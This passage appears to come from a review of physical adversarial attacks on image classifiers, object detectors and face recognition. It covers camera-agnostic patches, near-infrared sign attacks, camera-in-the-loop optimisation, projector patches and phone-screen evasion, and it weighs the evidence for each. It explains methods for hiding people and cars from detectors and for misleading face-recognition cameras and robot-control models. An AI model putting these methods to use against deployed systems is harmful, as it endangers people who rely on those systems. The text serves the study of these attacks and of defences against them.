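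SAC ("Segment and Complete") tries to locate a patch and remove it from the picture. Under the full attack, it raised average precision from 37.7% to 46.0% on digital images but did not change it on photographs. Printing and capture had changed the patches' appearance, so SAC may not have recognised them.

Adversarial training, which retrains the detector on correctly labelled attacked images, worked far better. It cut physical ASR to 10.8% or less in every combination and lowered average precision on unattacked digital images by at most one point. Training on patches made without an ISP model reduced the full CAP's ASR to 1.7%, so the defender did not need to simulate cameras.

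The retrained detectors scored higher on attacked digital images (91.6% to 96.3%) than on unattacked ones (about 84%), possibly because they learned to treat this kind of patch as a sign that a person is present. This would protect against similar patches but not necessarily against a new one optimised to mislead the retrained detector. The reported tests used only the existing patches, so they probably overstate the protection against an attacker who adapts.

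### Other tests across cameras

An infrared attack that used no ISP model also transferred to a second camera. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone an infrared lamp at traffic signs through a transparent film printed with small squares, which block the light and leave a pattern on the sign. People can't see infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, mostly as extra red.

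Zimmer and colleagues chose the position of the squares by random search, using only the classifier's output probabilities. Their transformation model included viewing angle, distance, brightness, misalignment and motion blur. They fitted the colour change to measurements under different levels of ambient light.

Zimmer and colleagues tested transfer indoors on two cameras with different sensors, using ten patterns designed to make a classifier mistake a speed limit for a much lower one. All ten produced the chosen label on the first camera and nine did on the second. With so few patterns, the 95% interval for the second camera's success rate runs from about 60% to 98%. They expect the attack to work on other sensors too, because most respond similarly to near-infrared light. That argument doesn't extend to visible colours, which cameras process in more varied ways. The squares in the patterns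 were also large, each 14 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so ordinary denoising or demosaicing would hardly affect them.

The Full Distance Attack and the patterns of Jan and colleagues also kept most of their effect on other phones, although neither used worst-case optimisation. Bold patterns therefore often transfer between consumer cameras, and worst-case optimisation may improve on transfer that is already fairly good.

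*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* compared pictures of three printed patches taken with a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. The phone's pictures were closest to the digital originals for all three patches. The comparison measured pixel differences, not attack success on each camera, so it shows that cameras record the same print differently but not whether the differences affect a detector.

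Some research on "multi-camera" attacks deals with differences in viewpoint rather than the differences in image processing that CAP targets. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) optimised patches to mislead three cameras that view the same object from the left, centre and right of a car.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of CAP's six-camera test. Woo and Lee cite the test as evidence that differences between cameras can strongly affect an attack, but did not repeat it. The claim that worst-case settings make a patch work on almost any camera therefore rests on one printed patch, one detector and four photo sessions.

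## Using a real camera during optimisation

No simulation, including the one used for the Camera-Agnostic Patch, covers everything a camera does. An attacker who has a suitable camera can photograph the pattern during optimisation instead of simulating the photograph.

### The capture loop

Each step of the optimisation goes as follows:

1. Print, project or display the current pattern $p_k$.
2. Photograph it, then straighten and crop the photograph so that its pixels line up with the pattern's.
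3. Run the model on the result and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph's pixels.
4. Apply this gradient to the pattern as if the camera had changed nothing.

For an attack that moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ per step, the update is

$$p_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(p_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big)\Big|_{x=A(C_\omega(p_k))}\Big)$$

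where $A$ straightens and crops, $y$ is the true label and clip keeps the pattern within its limits. This is the straight-through estimator with the whole capture chain as the step that has no usable derivative. The photograph already contains the camera's noise, image processing and compression, so the attacker doesn't need to model them.

Measuring the exact gradient would take far too long. *SPAA* calculates that a small projected picture would need 256×256×3 = 196,608 photographs per step. Its equipment took 500 photographs in three minutes, so one step would take about 20 hours. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, avoided gradients. They projected a single coloured square, photographed and classified the scene, and used an evolutionary search to choose the next squares to try. Each search took 200 photographs.

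The straight-through loop needs only one photograph per step, but the time each step takes depends on the medium. A projector or screen changes the pattern in a fraction of a second, while paper needs a new print every time. If printing and photographing a sheet took two minutes, 500 steps would take almost 17 hours. Each photograph also captures just one scene, with one camera and one draw of the noise, so optimising for 20 different conditions would take about 20 photographs per step. The photographs must also be aligned with the pattern, because a crop that is off by one pixel assigns each gradient value to the wrong part of it.

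### Small-norm perturbations on paper

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) used this loop in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* to make small-norm perturbations that survive printing. In the forward pass, they printed the altered images, photographed the sheet and ran the classifier on the cropped photographs. In the backward pass, they treated printing and photographing as the identity function. Their code adds the difference between the photograph and the file to the file as a constant, so the classifier receives the photograph's pixel values while the gradient flows to the file.

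The experiment followed the set-up of Kurakin and colleagues, with a colour laser printer, a hand-held iPhone 13 Pro and a ResNet-50 classifier. Each sheet held six ImageNet images, with printed markers that let software find and straighten them. The researchers compared one-step FGSM with PGD, which took 12 steps of one brightness level each. One PGD run needed 13 sheets, including one for the random starting pattern, and the whole experiment needed 113.

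The classifier recognised five of the six unaltered images, both as files and in photographs. The table shows how many of the six it recognised in photographs of the altered prints.

| Limit per pixel | FGSM, camera ignored | FGSM, camera in the loop | PGD, camera ignored | PGD, camera in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 levels | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 levels | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
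| 16 levels | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Without the camera, PGD misled the classifier on every digital image, but once the images were printed, the classifier again recognised three of them at limits of 4 and 8 levels and two at 16. If these were among the five it had recognised at first, the destruction rates were 60% and 40% respectively. Kurakin and colleagues measured similar rates for their basic iterative method on random images. With the camera in the loop and a limit of 16 levels, PGD needed only five steps to make the classifier wrong on every image.

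The loop helped PGD at every limit, which is encouraging, but the test used only six images. One was misclassified from the start, so "zero accuracy" means five new errors. Xu and colleagues also took only one photograph of each sheet, so the test doesn't show whether a finished print would still work from another angle, under another lamp or with another phone.

One result suggests that the perturbations were specific to this equipment. At limits of 4 levels and above, the PGD perturbations made with the camera misled the classifier completely in photographs, but the classifier still recognised three of the six digital files. The researchers attribute this to optimising only for photographs. A camera and printer that reproduced the file more faithfully might therefore weaken the attack.

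### Is the approximate gradient good enough?

Xu and colleagues argue that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching pixel in the photograph, so the approximate gradient always has the correct sign, which is the only part of the gradient that FGSM and PGD use.

This would be true if each pixel in the file affected only one pixel in the photograph. Suppose instead that blur leaves half of a pixel's light in place and sends a quarter to each neighbour. If the gradient at the three pixels in the photograph is −2, +1 and −2, brightening the middle pixel in the file changes the loss by

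$$0.25\cdot(-2)+0.5\cdot 1+0.25\cdot(-2)=-0.5$$

per level, while the loop assumes +1 and moves the pixel the wrong way. Such errors are most likely in fine detail, where neighbouring gradients often have opposite signs. A broad shape, whose pixels all need to move in the same direction, is much less affected.

The loss in photographs was still well below the digital attack's. Xu and colleagues blame imperfect cropping and the limited range of pixel values that a photograph can reach, and they call printing the major obstacle. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested patches on "paper dolls", which were printed photographs of people dressed in printed patches. The patches worked less well than in digital tests. Because the prints were very accurate, the paper attributes the drop to pixelation, camera processing and compression instead. Both explanations may be correct, because an office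 laser printer can easily lose a difference of four levels but not the bold colours of a patch.

### How Xu and colleagues judged "imperceptible"

Xu and colleagues called the perturbations imperceptible because the change to each pixel was limited, and included example photographs for readers to inspect. They didn't test whether people could see the changes. The limit applies to the image file, but a passer-by sees the print, where the printer may have strengthened or weakened the pattern. A direct test would show people pairs of clean and altered prints and ask which is altered. The claim would hold if they were right about half the time.

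The paper's second experiment places patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, instead of using a camera. CARLA's rendering software has no usable derivative, so the forward pass uses the simulator's picture and the backward pass uses a simple perspective transformation that puts the patch in the same place. A painting on a billboard, altered by at most 8 levels, reduced a detector's average precision from 43.29% to 4.22% on 20 images. A patch with no limit on its alteration, optimised without the simulator's rendering, reduced it only to 38.73%. This supports the method, because the rendered lighting clearly mattered, but it isn't evidence about real cameras. *UNDREAM* (2025), a tool that links a photorealistic simulator to a differentiable renderer, argues that gradients from such flat transformations don't suit complex three-dimensional objects.

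### Learning patches with a projector

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) replaced the printer with a projector in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. Their framework, PAPLA, projects a patch onto an object, photographs the scene and uses an existing digital attack to calculate the next version of the patch from the photograph.

They first compared digital patches with the same patches printed as stickers. The digital patches lowered two detectors' average confidence in five objects from 0.97 to 0.66, but the stickers lowered it only to 0.90. Across a stereo camera, a phone and a dashboard camera, 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the stickers. Even when nothing in the scene changed, 78.26% of pixels differed between photographs taken 30 seconds apart (about 90% on the stereo camera and just over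 70% on the other two). A pixel counted as different even if its value changed by a single level, so these percentages make the differences seem more serious than they are.

The main test compared digitally optimised stickers with patches optimised through the projector. The table shows the YOLOv3 detector's confidence in each object under DPatch, one of the two attacks tested. Lower confidence is better for the attacker. With two lenses, the researchers used the higher of the two confidence scores.

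| Object | Sticker, one lens | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Toy-sized car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The projected patches did much better, but learning with a camera may not be the only reason. A projector adds light, and some of it falls outside the patch. The projected patches changed the picture about four times as much as the stickers, measured by $L_2$ distance. In Nichols and Jasper's experiment, plain white light alone reduced the classifier's confidence in a toy aeroplane from 1.00 to 0.15, while a randomly placed square reduced it to 0.11 and the optimised square to 0.13. Biton and colleagues don't report projecting the digitally optimised patches or plain light of the same brightness, so the benefit of learning with a camera remains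 uncertain.

The patches also seem to have depended on the viewpoint, since a second lens right beside the first raised the car's score from 0.16 to 0.59.

### What happened when conditions changed

Biton and colleagues repeated the attack on the car under 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and angle. They learned a new patch for each combination, so the results show under which conditions PAPLA can learn a patch, but not how well a finished patch works when those conditions change.

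| Condition | Median fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Distance: 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0.65%, 15.91%, 76.53% |
| Projector: 1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 lumens | 6.74%, 9.18%, 29.60% |
| Angle: −20°, 0° and 20° | 10.51%, 45.49%, 6.34% |
| Room light: 100, 200 and 400 lux | 12.67%, 10.56%, 8.86% |

Only distance had a statistically clear effect, and the direction of that effect is misleading because the detector was probably already close to failing at 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance, it missed the car even without a patch. The researchers call the method robust to room light, but 400 lux is ordinary office lighting, about a hundredth as bright as the midday light in Man and colleagues' outdoor tests.

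The colour of the surface mattered as well. The patch reduced the detector's confidence by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 45% on a blue cup. Outdoors, PAPLA hid a parked car completely and reduced confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39, though the scores fluctuated a lot during learning. A good score on one photograph may therefore be luck, so a finished patch needs testing on new photographs.

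Patches learned with the projector also seemed to transfer better to other detectors. Excluding the detector that the attack targeted, patches from the second attack, NAP, reduced confidence by about 49% on average, compared with about 41% for digital patches tested digitally. For DPatch, the figures were about 22% and 18%. With the targeted detector included, the NAP averages were 52.4% and 39.1%.

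PAPLA can't attack moving objects, because the projector can't follow them, and it can't attack hollow objects such as bicycles. The attacker also needs a clear line of sight, and onlookers may notice the projected light.

### Screens instead of prints

A phone screen can change its pattern as quickly as a projector and can move with the attacker. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) present DiPA, an attack in which a person holds a phone near their mouth so that a commercial face-recognition camera fails to identify them.

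DiPA optimises each patch on three open face-recognition models, in the hope that it will transfer to the camera. It doesn't use the camera during optimisation because the camera gives no gradients and allows few attempts. Five volunteers each tried five patches five times. The camera reported the wrong identity in 48% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks displayed on the same phone screen. The camera still recognised people when the screen was black, white or randomly patterned, so covering part of the face doesn't explain the result.

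Leonenkova and colleagues left out the usual smoothness penalty because a screen can show fine detail that a printer can't. But a second version with the penalty succeeded more often (56%) and did better on two other face-recognition systems. The difference on the camera is only ten trials out of 125, so it may be chance. Still, there is good reason to expect the penalty to help on screens, because the lens, sensor and image processor remove fine detail whether it is printed or shown on a screen.

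Screens differ from prints in other ways that matter to a camera:

- A screen produces its own light. White paper under 400 lux has a luminance of about 100 candelas per square metre, so a screen at 500 is five times brighter and may overexpose. In midday sun the paper reaches about 10,000, and the same screen looks dark.
- A screen mixes red, green and blue light instead of ink, so its colour errors are different from a printer's. A pattern tuned on a screen may need new colours before printing.
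- The screen's grid of dots can interfere with the grid of sensor pixels and create false bands, known as moiré. If the dots repeat every 1.1 sensor pixels, faint bands appear about 11 pixels apart. *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) uses simulated moiré as the adversarial perturbation itself.
- Some screens flicker, which a rolling shutter can record as stripes.

Bagley and colleagues used screens because they are convenient for experiments, but an adversarial example that works on a screen may not work in print.

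### Real captures compared with simulation

A real photograph records the exact output of the capture chain at one moment, but the gradient has to be approximated. Simulating the camera makes an exact gradient available, although the simulation doesn't quite match a real camera. Phan and colleagues found that even when a proxy for the camera produced images that looked right, its gradients were often too poor for a successful attack.

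*SPAA* comes closest to testing both approaches on the same task. Huang and Ling compared three attacks on three classifiers in 13 projector set-ups. Their own method trains a network on 500 photographs to predict what the camera will capture, and optimises the projection through it. The second, Nichols and Jasper's search with a larger square, photographs every candidate. The third attacks the digital picture first, then uses another network, trained on the same 500 photographs, to compute the projection. In the results below, all three attacks changed the picture by similar amounts, and the ranges cover the three classifiers.

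| Method | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Search with real photographs | 0% | 8–23% |
| Digital attack, then correction | 20–41% | 85–100% |
| Optimisation through the learned camera model | 68–92% | 100% |

*SPAA* had a gradient and could change the whole projection, while the search had no gradient and could change only one square, so the first row doesn't show that real photographs are worse than simulation. The fairer comparison in the last two rows favours putting the camera model inside the optimisation. Correcting the picture afterwards can fail because the digital attack may require changes that a projector can't make, such as brightening a shadow it can't reach.

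*SPAA* needed 10 minutes for 33 patterns, while the search needed 33 minutes. A straight-through loop might be much faster than the search. At the same camera speed, 50 steps would take about 18 seconds of photography for one pattern and 10 minutes for 33, if the approximate gradient needed no extra steps. Real captures would then be faster for a single pattern, but a learned model, once trained, produces further patterns in almost no extra time.

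Simulation has a clearer advantage when the camera moves. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) built a three-dimensional model of each scene from photographs taken at 18 positions and optimised one projection for all 18 positions. From 20 new positions, the projection caused a wrong label in 75% of cases and the attacker's chosen label in 32%, compared with 58% and 7% for *SPAA*, which learns only one position. In a separate test, the rate of wrong labels rose from 51% with one simulated viewpoint to 69% with five and 83% with twelve. For each scene, *VIPA* took about 15 minutes to train and 30 to 45 minutes to optimise. A capture loop with the same 30 steps and 18 viewpoints would need 540 photographs, and either 18 cameras or one that someone keeps moving.

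Some attacks use the camera only once, to measure its colour response. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021) compensates for the response of the projector, the surface and the camera, then projects a single pattern. Without the compensation, the classifier was still correct. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, photographs a printed colour chart with the robot's own camera and fits a third-order polynomial to the colour changes. It keeps this correction fixed during optimisation and adds random brightness and noise. Like the small network in *TRAP*, the polynomial corrects only colour.

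None of these studies compares real captures with a simulated camera using the same kind of pattern and the same optimiser. Xu and colleagues and Biton and colleagues compared their loops only with digital attacks that did not use the real camera during optimisation. None of the studies uses a real photograph for the forward pass and a proxy network for the gradient either, although Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defined their approximation broadly enough to allow it. That combination would keep the exact photograph and could correct the sign errors that blur causes, but the attacker would have to both take the photographs and train the proxy.
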